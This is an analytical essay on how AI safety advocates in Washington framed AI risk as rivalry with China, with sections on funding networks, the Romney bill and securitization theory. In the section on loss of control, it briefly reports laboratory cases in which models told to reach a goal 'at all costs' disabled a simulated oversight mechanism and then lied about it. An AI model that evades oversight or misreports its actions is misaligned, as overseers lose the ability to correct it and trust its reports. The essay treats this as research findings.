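# AI safety and the China argument in Washington: what national-security framing gained and what it cost

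## How AI safety advocates came to Washington

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, especially catastrophic misuse and loss of control over the systems. By 2023, people who worked on these dangers, or took money from donors who cared about them, held posts in Senate offices, federal agencies and the think tanks that advise both. Officials in Washington were already worried that China would get ahead in AI. Some safety advocates adopted this concern, or at least the language used to express it. Their defenders say that Congress and the executive branch would not have listened otherwise. Their critics, some of whom want much the same safety rules, think the choice did lasting damage.

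### What the advocates feared and what they asked for

Misuse is the easier fear to explain. Software that finds flaws in a hospital's network can help the hospital or a thief, and a system that explains laboratory methods may explain them to somebody who wants to make a pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the science, with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. It reports that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

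Loss of control means an AI system acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it in ways they cannot stop or correct. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This can happen without hostile intent, because developers train a model on examples and cannot fully predict what it will learn from them. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a behavior that matched the goal only during training.

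AI safety advocates worry about losing control of systems that plan well, can deceive, and have access to something important. Researchers have produced rough early versions of this behaviour in the laboratory. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. A real loss of control would require a system that is both able and inclined to undermine its overseers, and people would have to deploy it where it could do damage. Experts disagree sharply about how likely that is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

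Both dangers grow as AI systems become more capable, so the advocates focus on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. They also look ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental work, and to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds them.

They wanted the government to ensure that developers tested models for dangerous capabilities before release and reported incidents afterwards. They also wanted developers to guard a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. Many also wanted limits on who could develop the most advanced systems, but advocates disagreed about this. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, circulated a plan for government licences that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, according to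 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also urged licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, opposed licensing two months after Alstott circulated his plan, because it "looks like picking winners".

The list also came to include export controls, which are legal limits on selling or transferring goods, software or technology abroad. In AI they mainly concern advanced chips. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Anthropic made a submission to the White House science office in March 2025 that asked for both strong methods of evaluating the security risks of AI models and strict chip controls on countries such as China. Chip controls have to name the countries they apply to, while a test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen is the same whoever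 built the model.

### The organisations

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which directs the giving of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. The organisation, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, dates its support for AI safety to 2015, seven years before ChatGPT (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It has helped the couple give away at least $4 billion, some of which paid for malaria vaccine trials and campaigns for farm animals.

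Open Philanthropy's largest early grant in Washington went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that it launched in January 2019 with $55 million over five years. Jason Matheny, the founding director, had run the American intelligence community's research agency and, before that, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. In its published case for the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy stresses his credibility with defence and intelligence officials.

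The same document warns that security officials are often too focused on technological superiority, and that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make accidents and arms races much worse. Open Philanthropy was paying for people who could talk to those officials and make them more careful. Its listed reservations about the grant included the chance that CSET would draw regulators to AI too early, but not the chance that CSET would strengthen the pursuit of superiority.

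Matheny later oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House. Open Philanthropy had written that it would reconsider its support for CSET if he left, but it remained the main funder. CSET reported more than $100 million in total funding for 2019 to 2025. By then former staff were working at the National Security Council, in the White House science office and in Congress.

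Matheny then became chief executive of RAND, a think tank with old ties to the American military. In the spring of 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, and let Matheny decide how to spend the money. Alstott, who wrote the licensing plan, had worked alongside Matheny in the White House.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began in 2022 with Open Philanthropy's money, pays the salaries of fellows who advise on technology in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico, in one of several exposés of the network, found Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity in the offices of all three senators Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on for AI legislation. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme pursues no particular policy goals and does not select people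 for their belief in long-term AI risks.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022, organised a public letter warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". Senior people at the leading AI companies signed it.

Anthropic is an awkward member of this group. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 because they were alarmed at how fast OpenAI was moving, and it has pressed for safety measures ever since. But it also builds frontier models, called Claude, and competes with the companies those measures would bind. Moskovitz was an early investor, and in September 2023 Matheny joined the trust that helps govern the company.

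### Why China was already a concern

Washington was already anxious about China when AI safety advocates arrived. *Who's Afraid of the PRC?* (Kuntz, 2024) traces that anxiety through years of Chinese espionage (including the theft of data from the federal government's personnel office), American companies' complaints about stolen intellectual property, and confrontations in the South China Sea. The first Trump presidency, the repression of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang and, later, the pandemic hardened opinion. By the early 2020s, both parties had many China hawks, who favour confronting or containing China over accommodating it, and few politicians wanted to look soft on China.

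AI entered this quarrel in July 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major theoretical breakthroughs and lead in some areas by 2025, and be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. But in the full text, available in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), the State Council conceded that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The United States would move to cut off China's supply of those chips in October 2022. The State Council also told officials to minimise risk and keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable", and it wanted China to be able to assess and control the security of AI by 2025.

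American readers mostly took away the date 2030. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) called the goal "attention-grabbing" and pointed out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the state set any targets. The caution was fair but had little effect on the mood. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history published by Transformer, a news outlet whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, quotes a sponsored article in The Atlantic by the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS that placed the contest on a level with the space race or above it. In 2018 Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with Matheny as a member. Its 2021 report said China's progress should concern all Americans and called for more research money,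 closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

AI was at first a minor part of the House of Representatives' work on China. Republicans formed a China Task Force in May 2020, and the technology chapter of its report dealt mostly with Chinese equipment for 5G mobile networks. Democrats declined to join the task force, but most of them later supported creating the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party to examine American rivalry with Beijing. The House approved the committee by 365 votes to 65 on 10 January 2023. According to The Hill's *House easily passes resolution to create bipartisan China select committee*, 146 Democrats voted in favour, and all the votes against came from Democrats.

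The committee can investigate and recommend but cannot write laws, according to Roll Call's *House finds bipartisan agreement on a China-focused committee* (2023). Mike Gallagher, its first chairman, thought China was a greater challenge than the Soviet Union had been at its height. Jim McGovern, a Democrat who backed the committee, said he did not want it to become a place that "perpetuates anti-Asian hate". Michael McCaul, the Republican who had led the earlier task force, called the Chinese Communist Party "an existential threat to our nation" in a statement from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul Applauds Creation of House Select Committee on China* (2023). Senior members of Congress were already using the word "existential" about China four months before the letter about extinction from AI.

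AI has since become central to the committee's work. In November 2026, it released *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* jointly with the chairman of the Homeland Security Committee. The inquiry examined where Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, came from, whether their makers had copied American systems without permission, and how companies around the world obtain them. The questions listed in the announcement of its findings do not include whether a model from any country might escape its developers' control.

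### Turning points, 2016 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy is in its second year of funding AI safety |
| July 2017 | China publishes its AI development plan |
| 2018 | Congress creates the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence |
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy funds the launch of CSET |
| 2021 | The commission reports; former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
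| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts sales of advanced chips to China |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| January 2023 | The House creates the Select Committee |
| May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction letter |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes that order; the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model |
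| Summer 2025 | The Trump administration's AI Action Plan declares a race for "global dominance" |
| 2026 | A run of incidents involving AI models puts safety back in the news |
| November 2026 | The Select Committee reports on Chinese AI models, and its chairman asks the next Congress to keep it going |

Talk of an AI race with China continued after the presidency changed in 2025, but much of the policy that had accompanied it was dropped. According to Transformer, officials under Biden wanted to slow China down by denying it chips, while officials under Trump wanted to win by selling American technology as widely as possible and removing regulation at home.

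Samm Sacks of the think tank New America doubts that rivalry is the right way to think about AI, but told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2017 that an AI race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". By 2025, according to The Cairo Review, Amodei firmly supported winning that race.

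Sacks's remark, if it is right, only partly answers whether safety advocates had to argue in terms of rivalry with China and whether doing so helped them on balance. Officials might have listened for some other reason, and being heard did little for the advocates unless it led to measures that make a catastrophe less likely or less severe. Any such gains have to be weighed against the trust and allies the advocates lost, and against what the officials who listened came to think the danger was.

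## What counts as national-security framing

Samm Sacks's open secret was about the word "China", but an advocate can present AI as a security matter without mentioning any country. Invoking China and invoking security tend to lead to different laws, but arguments over AI safety in Washington often treat them as the same thing.

A frame is a way of presenting a problem that defines what the danger is, whom it threatens and who should deal with it. The frame can change while the facts stay the same. *The threat of thinking in threats*, a study of how governments talk about disease, describes how health problems increasingly became security concerns over three decades. The UN Security Council, which usually deals with war, took up HIV/AIDS and Ebola.

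### Three framings and four sentences

National-security framing presents an AI problem as a threat to the country and a job for defence, intelligence or trade-control bodies. The threat may be a terrorist, a spy, a foreign army or the software itself. China-competition framing is a narrower kind, in which the danger is that China gets ahead in AI. Shared-threat framing presents advanced AI as a danger to every country, whoever builds it.

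In China-competition framing, safety depends on relative position. The United States is safe if it leads China, and a flaw that affects American and Chinese models equally doesn't matter because it leaves that lead unchanged. On the shared-threat view, a lead alone doesn't protect the United States, because the leading country's model may be the one that causes the disaster.

Suppose a witness before a Senate committee has time for a single sentence.

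| The witness's sentence | Framing | Policies it supports | Policies it undercuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A terrorist could use a model to make a pathogen." | National security | Tests before release; safeguards against misuse | Unrestricted release of model weights |
| "Spies could steal a model." | National security, shading into China competition | Security standards for weights; vetting of staff | Open release; research exchanges with foreigners |
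| "Slowing down lets China win." | China competition | Chip export controls; faster building of data centres | Licensing; long reviews before release; a pause |
| "A model nobody controls endangers everyone." | Shared threat | Tests for loss of control; limits on training; agreements with China | Racing; reliance on an American lead |

The sentence about the pathogen is as much a reason to test American models as Chinese ones, but it doesn't cover loss of control. A model could refuse every question about pathogens and still act against its developers' intentions.

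The sentence about spies is ambiguous, since the thief might be a criminal who would misuse the model or a Chinese laboratory that would use it to catch up. Both possibilities call for better security. But an official who cares mainly about the American lead over China may want the company to improve its security and then develop AI faster. Secrecy also hurts safety by preventing outsiders from checking the company's work.

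Once a committee accepts that slowing down lets China win, it will judge every safety rule by how many months of its lead the US would lose. It will see a ninety-day review as giving China ninety days. Rules that cause no delay can still pass this test, and an advocate can always reply that a disaster at home would lose the race too. But the advocate is then defending safety as a means of winning, and has to give way wherever safety and speed really conflict.

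The shared-threat argument, that AI itself is the danger, is awkward to make in Washington because there is no enemy to defeat and the most ambitious remedies need China's cooperation. It can still be made to a security audience, since a system that nobody controls would threaten the United States along with everyone else. It remains a shared-threat argument even when the audience is a general at the Pentagon.

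### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

Real proposals mix the framings. On 19 December 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King introduced the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The title fits the framing of a race with China, but the bill never mentions China and uses the word "dominance" only in its title. The closest it comes is a non-binding clause saying that the domestic industry should be able to keep an advantage over "foreign adversaries".

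Most of the bill concerned the companies that build frontier models. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and that people in the United States could use. Developers would have had to follow federal standards for protecting weights and for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses. Before releasing a model, they would have had to run a government-designed evaluation and send the results to a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office could take up to 90 days to review the model and could prohibit its release. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison, and other breaches carried fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill would also have required chip sellers and cloud-computing companies to check the identity of foreign customers.

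A veto over releases is close to the licensing that Jeff Alstott and Sam Altman had urged in 2023, but the sponsors presented it differently. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, they compared the reviews to those of CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment in American companies, and promised a "presumption of approval". The new office was meant to keep the American industry "dominant over our foreign adversaries".

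Safety groups described the same bill in other terms. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, MacKenzie wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that it would guard against "misuse and misalignment". Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* called it the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier AI.

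That praise was fair on misuse, but misalignment is much harder to find in the bill's text. The office could have required tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, so it could have tested for a model's tendency to resist shutdown only if that tendency bore on one of those five. The bill defined "deploy" as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so the pre-release review would not have covered a model that a company used only internally. For other dangers, the office would have had to study new risks and report to Congress, with the first study due within three years.

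Sorting bills by title would therefore misclassify this one. Its title suggested competition with China, but its duties were based on the sentence about the terrorist, and it barely addressed loss of control. Romney hoped it would be a starting point for discussion with the incoming administration. That Congress ended two weeks later, and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists the bill as defunct.

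### Securitization

Securitization theory, from international relations, explains how an issue becomes a security matter. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of what others call the Copenhagen School, set it out in a 1998 book, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes the steps. A speaker with some authority, such as a minister or a general, declares that something with a claim to survive, usually the state, faces a threat to its existence. An audience, which may be the public or other members of the elite, then accepts or rejects the claim. If the audience accepts it, the issue has been securitized, and the speaker can justify exceptional measures that normal politics would not allow, such as suspending civil rights or going to war. A speaker who has not yet persuaded the audience has made only a "securitizing move".

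The number of deaths does not decide whether a harm counts as a national-security issue. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Futerman (2024) imagines a country whose coal plant kills ten people a year across the border through air pollution. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant. If the same country fired a missile that killed five people, the neighbour might seriously consider bombing the launch site.

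Security language alone does not suspend normal rules. The Romney bill had a security rationale, but it was ordinary regulation. It went to a Senate committee like any other bill and provided for appeals and enforcement through the courts. Some scholars do not require normal rules to be suspended. *Securitizing HIV/AIDS*, a study of China's response to the disease, looks for a declaration by top leaders, an audience that accepts it, and a subsequent shift in money, policy or practice. A new export control could meet those criteria with normal rules still in place.

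The Copenhagen scholars distrusted the process they described because they thought security language puts the state at the centre and invites responses that escalate beyond anyone's control. This can happen through the security dilemma, in which a state arms to defend itself, its rivals cannot tell defence from attack and arm too, and all of them end up less safe. Some critics reply that certain problems are bad enough to justify the risk. They usually cite climate change, where treating the problem as an emergency might at last mobilise enough resources. AI safety advocates in Washington took much the same gamble when they adopted security language.

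### The nation or humanity

Buzan and Wæver later used "macrosecuritization" for cases where the threatened thing is larger than a state, such as a civilisation or the whole of humanity. Nathan Sears wrote his doctoral dissertation on why states so rarely take exceptional measures to protect everybody. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* includes its abstract.

Sears starts from the fact that no world authority can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf, so the great powers have to agree that a danger threatens everyone and matters more than their rivalries. Two accounts of the danger compete within each country. "Humanity securitization" holds that the technology threatens humankind and that states should restrain themselves together, while "national securitization" holds that the rival is the threat and that the nation needs more power. When the national account prevails,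 fear of the rival outweighs fear of the technology, and the common effort fails. Sears thought the outcome depended on how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups influenced the state, and what leaders believed. He studied the attempt to put atomic energy under international control from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014.

Futerman applied this theory to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to reach superintelligence first. By Futerman's count, "national security" appears 31 times in the essay and "humanity" six times. Of the seven uses of "existential", three are about a race with China, and only one is clearly about a risk that AI poses to humanity.

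Word counts show little more than emphasis, but the rest of Futerman's case does not depend on them. If officials come to believe that national survival depends on superiority in AI, a moratorium or a joint international project will look to them like surrender. Aschenbrenner answers that a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to work on safety. Futerman doubts that a security establishment would ever consider its lead comfortable enough. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed, and during the Cold War American officials feared a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Futerman wants model weights protected, but thinks ordinary politics could achieve this. Defenders of the China argument disagree most sharply on this last point, because they think ordinary politics would have achieved very little.

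Futerman concedes that the national message may be easier to sell. An unnamed scholar told Futerman that Aschenbrenner "had a choice between making a large impact and making a positive one".

History only partly supports this argument. Futerman lists the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons as cases where the appeal to humanity at least partly worked. But *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) concludes that no such attempt has yet succeeded for nuclear weapons or climate change. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, and in one work's account national self-interest blocked one nuclear agreement and later made another possible. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under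 the control of an international body. By that account, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to lock in American nuclear dominance, while the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both had an interest in stopping the spread of the bomb.

It is also unclear how much of the damage the framing itself causes. Governments that already distrust each other will find a national account of any new danger more convincing, and two of Sears's three conditions, the balance of power and the beliefs of leaders, exist before any advocate speaks. If rivalry produces the framing, safety advocates who avoid mentioning China will change less than Futerman hopes. Timing may also matter. *Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in*, a 2026 journal article that its author summarises in *My new article on how x-risky technology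 gets locked in*, finds that leaders did not agree on how dangerous the bomb was until they had already built their defences around it.

Even an appeal to all of humanity raises the question of who would hold the emergency powers. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, replied to Sears's earlier work by asking whether a policy justified this way safeguards humanity or globalises power. States would still enforce the policy, and the strongest states would do most of the enforcing.

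### Elbe's dilemma

Campaigners against AIDS faced a similar choice a generation earlier. The UN Security Council discussed AIDS as a security threat in January 2000 and passed a resolution on it in July. *The National Security Implications of HIV/AIDS* (Feldbaum, Lee and Patel, 2006) reports that the directors of UNAIDS and the Global Fund called HIV an extraordinary security threat in order to appeal to states' strategic interests.

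In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), the international relations scholar Stefan Elbe argued that security language could bring the epidemic attention and money, but would also shift the response from civil society to armies and intelligence services, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people living with HIV. It would tie help to narrow national interest, so a government might treat its soldiers and elite first. Describing the illness as an overwhelming threat would also undo efforts to make people less afraid of those who had it. Elbe did not think securitization theory could settle whether the benefits justified these dangers. Knowing the dangers could only help people frame the disease as a security issue in ways that reduced them.

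Feldbaum and colleagues found that the security argument had taken AIDS to the highest levels of international politics and increased both commitment and funding. But direct evidence that AIDS made states unstable was lacking. In 1998 UNAIDS had estimated that rates of sexually transmitted disease in armed forces were generally two to five times those among civilians, whereas later estimates put HIV in armies at or slightly above the civilian rate. Feldbaum and colleagues also warned that governments might classify health data about their troops, steer money towards strategically useful countries, or decide that a rival army's infections were to their own advantage. Nearly two decades later, *Health security* (2025) judged that the framing had produced policies to protect rich countries, but accepted that the money had benefited the countries that received it.

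Much of this applies to AI, including the appeal of a powerful patron and the risk that the patron's interests take over. In one respect, the choice is harder for AI safety advocates. An argument about competition with China can persuade officials to speed up the technology that the advocates fear, whereas no security official saw spreading HIV faster as the way to beat a rival.

### When a measure counts

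Elbe's dilemma is that framing a cause as a security issue can bring it attention and money but can also harm it. For AI safety advocates in Washington, the attention came as access, that is, policymakers heard, consulted or employed them. They wanted this access to produce safety-relevant policy, meaning measures that reduce the chance or scale of severe AI harm, or that give the government the information or power to do so.

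Three questions help decide whether the framing led to any safety-relevant policy: whether a measure gives the government information about frontier developers or constrains what they do, whether the framing helped cause it, and whether it lasted.

The answer to the first question should specify which developers and which danger. A chip control may constrain a laboratory in Shanghai without affecting one in San Francisco. Testing whether a model helps with pathogens doesn't show whether it would resist its overseers.

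It is hardest to show that national-security framing caused a measure to pass. The word "security" in a bill proves little, because congressional staff can add it to a measure that would have passed anyway. There is stronger evidence if the same proposal failed when its supporters argued for it on other grounds, or if legislators who had opposed it say the security argument changed their minds. If similar rules passed in places where nobody mentioned China, that would count against the claim that the framing made the difference.

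The test of durability is whether a measure outlasts the president or Congress that adopted it and whether anyone enforces it. A cancelled programme may still leave something useful behind, such as a testing method that companies keep using, and that counts for as long as it lasts.

The Romney bill would have done well on the first question for misuse and badly for loss of control. It never became law, so it cannot count as a policy gain from the framing. At most it is evidence that someone had access to lawmakers. It is hard to know who, because the bill's findings cite warnings from the Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence agencies, which had their own reasons to worry about terrorists with pathogens.

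## The argument for speaking of China, and the access it bought

People usually defend the China argument piecemeal, in forms such as advice to colleagues, accounts of meetings on Capitol Hill and remarks about how Washington works. Together, these make an argument with four premises.

1. Without the China argument, AI safety got no serious hearing in Washington.
2. With it, legislators and officials listened to safety advocates.
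3. Because they listened, the government adopted safety-relevant policy.
4. The costs were smaller than the gains, or would have come anyway.

### How much the defence has to prove

The strongest version of the defence holds that talking about China was a legitimate way to address American officials, whose job is to protect the United States. A congressman who hears that a technology endangers all of humanity has no obvious committee to take it to, but if he hears that it affects the contest with China, he has a committee, a budget and allies in both parties. Many advocates also thought dangerous systems might be only a few years away, which left little time to build a public movement first. On this view, advocates who refused to mention China would have avoided a moral compromise but had no effect on policy.

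The first premise can mean that only the China argument could get advocates a hearing, or that it got them one more easily. Suppose an advocate who talks only about loss of control gets a serious meeting in 5 of 20 congressional offices, and one who brings in China gets 12. The China argument has then gained 7 meetings, and its drawbacks have to be weighed against whatever those 7 offices went on to do. Those offices may well be the ones least interested in loss of control. If only the China argument could get a hearing, the first advocate would get no meetings, all 12 would count as gains, and almost any useful result would justify using the argument. But a single serious hearing obtained with another message would disprove this stronger claim, though not the weaker one.

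Washington was hawkish about China before the advocates arrived, so the harms of the China argument might have come anyway. The same reasoning suggests the advocates may have done little for safety either. The best answer is that many people were already warning about China and very few about loss of control, so an advocate who raised both would add little to the first and a lot to the second. That works for a junior staffer repeating what everyone in the building already believes, but less well for people who supplied the hawks with new arguments and policies. Transformer traces key work on the 2022 chip controls, for example, to a group that included Jason Matheny.

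### What people who made the pitch report

AE Studio, a technology company that also researches ways to prevent misalignment, spent months pitching AI safety to Republicans before the 2024 election. *Making a conservative case for alignment* describes its staff's meetings with representatives of the House's AI task force, senior congressional staffers and think-tank researchers. By the company's account, the meetings focused on technical basics, such as how little developers understand about the inside of their models and how predictably the models improve with scale. These explanations "consistently" alarmed listeners. Examples of weak security at the leading laboratories and of Chinese theft of intellectual property then made the problem seem more urgent.

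Speaking of China was therefore one of several things that helped. AE Studio gives at least as much credit to speaking as real conservatives, to patience, and to letting people absorb the idea of AGI before asking them for anything. Once they had absorbed it, some suggested measures of their own, including more money for the government's AI Safety Institute and Pentagon planning for AGI. This account fits the claim that speaking of China made access easier much better than the claim that access required it.

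AE Studio is also reporting its own success. It names no offices, gives no count of failed meetings and makes no comparison with a pitch that left China out. The policy it found most promising was a huge public and private research effort on neglected approaches to alignment, which is the kind of research it does. The company acknowledges this and says it was at first reluctant to ask.

AE Studio told Republicans that alignment need not slow progress or restrict open release, and it asked for neither. It expected the incoming government to reject any significant "alignment tax", a loss of speed or capability in exchange for safety. If that was right, its listeners would consider safety research but not most of the rules that other advocates wanted. Access on those terms could produce safety-relevant policy, but only policy that didn't slow developers, make their systems less capable or restrict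 open release.

Safety advocates give one another similar advice on forums. One participant with experience of talking to policymakers urged others to argue as American realists, because the government cares mainly about American interests and appeals to "humanity" often fail, especially when they come from foreign organisations. But arguing from American interests doesn't require arguing for a race. The same participant pointed out that Ronald Reagan had championed arms-control agreements. The participant thought that nobody still needed persuading that AI mattered to national security, and that advocates should now explain why Washington's usual answer to a dangerous technology, developing it first, doesn't protect against misalignment.

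Samm Sacks had no reason to flatter the practice she was criticising when she remarked that the word "China" gets anything done in Washington. But her remark is weaker support than it sounds, because "anything" includes much besides AI safety. Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026) collects examples from a few months of hearings. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, cited the race to argue for more coal. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, invoked it over a bill to let the president waive environmental rules for mineral refineries. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs, used it to attack the administration for selling chips to China. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, agreed that the competition is real but said people use it "to unlock" policies that ought to stand on their own merits.

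The phrase was also losing its force. In January 2026 Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, told a House hearing that talk of winning the AI race with China had become commonplace, and asked what strategies lay behind it. Safety advocates did not invent the argument. Roll Call notes that Senator Ted Cruz was warning about ceding AI leadership to China and Russia in 2016. The argument can gain safety advocates a hearing, but it does the same for everyone else who uses it, including supporters of coal, refineries and chip bans.

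Oliver Habryka, who runs a web forum popular with AI safety researchers, has a less flattering explanation of why advocates talk this way. He suspects that most of the hawks among them took up the view after working in Washington, where seeming friendly to China hurts a person's standing. People there find it hard to maintain both that AI will be enormously powerful and that there is no hurry to beat China to it, so they drift towards a view that causes them less trouble. On this account, advocates became hawkish less as a deliberate way to gain access than because they needed to in order to keep it.

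Habryka offered this as a best guess, and others disagreed. One recalled that CSET under Matheny debunked exaggerated claims about Chinese AI because it feared an arms race. Another remembered "we need to beat China" as the mainstream position in effective altruism shortly before ChatGPT, which would mean that some advocates were already hawks when they arrived in Washington. All of them were relying on impressions. But if Habryka is even partly right, many advocates never made the calculation that the four premises describe, and people whose jobs had changed their views were badly placed to notice the China argument's drawbacks.

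### Tactics and conviction

A tactical speaker mentions China because it works, and would stop if another argument worked equally well. A sincere hawk thinks a Chinese lead in AI would be a disaster. Only the tactical speaker needs the four premises, since the sincere hawk can reply that the warning is true.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether people who invoke China are sincere or using the argument to win support. In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of government dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. AE Studio warned advocates against feigning allegiance and wanted real conservatives to make the case.

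Dario Amodei has argued at length for an American lead. In a 2024 essay he set out an "entente" strategy, which he credited to a draft from RAND. As Transformer summarises it, allied countries would build AI quickly while keeping the most important chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits, or face a coalition with far better weapons. The plan depends on the coalition being able to control the AI it builds.

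Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. He soon started a hedge fund, now said to manage more than $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund gives him a financial interest in the build-out, though it also suggests that he believes his forecast. Ivanka Trump, whom AE Studio describes as influential with her father during his first term, publicly endorsed the essay.

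Sincere hawks can take loss of control seriously and still want to hurry. Let *p* be the extra chance of losing control that comes from hurrying, and *q* the chance of a Chinese victory that hurrying removes. Let *M* be the harm from losing control and *C* the harm from a Chinese victory. Hurrying makes sense if

*q* × *C* > *p* × *M*.

Safety advocates have argued about these quantities online, though without the symbols. One said that a race is a bad idea even if there is only a 5 per cent chance that alignment is hard. Another answered that many hawks consider the two harms about equally bad, so a 5 per cent risk won't deter anyone who thinks a Chinese victory is more likely than that. The reply was that China's values presumably include people being alive and mostly well. If a Chinese victory would be a tenth as bad as losing control, *q* has to be more than ten times *p* before hurrying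 makes sense. Much of the disagreement between hawks and their critics inside the safety movement is about *C*, which machine-learning research can't settle.

Dan Hendrycks had similar fears but reached a different conclusion. He directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction letter, and in March 2025 he published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Two months earlier Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in which he told President Trump that America must win the AI war. Hendrycks explained the paper on a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025).

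The argument begins with a laboratory whose AI can do AI research. It runs 100,000 copies around the clock, each far faster than a person, and progress may become explosive. Every country is in danger if the developers lose control, but even if they keep it, the country that owns the result might find every nuclear submarine or build a working missile shield, and its rivals could no longer deter it. Because the rivals' survival is at stake either way, Hendrycks expects them to threaten sabotage. He calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

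A state could carry out the threat without bombing anybody, for instance by disabling the power plant that feeds a data centre. Hendrycks therefore wants data centres built away from cities, so that sabotage doesn't cut off residents' power. He opposes an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because it would be impossible to hide and very provocative. He thinks the superpowers should cooperate to keep biological weapons capabilities away from terrorists, but can go on competing in chips, robots and drones.

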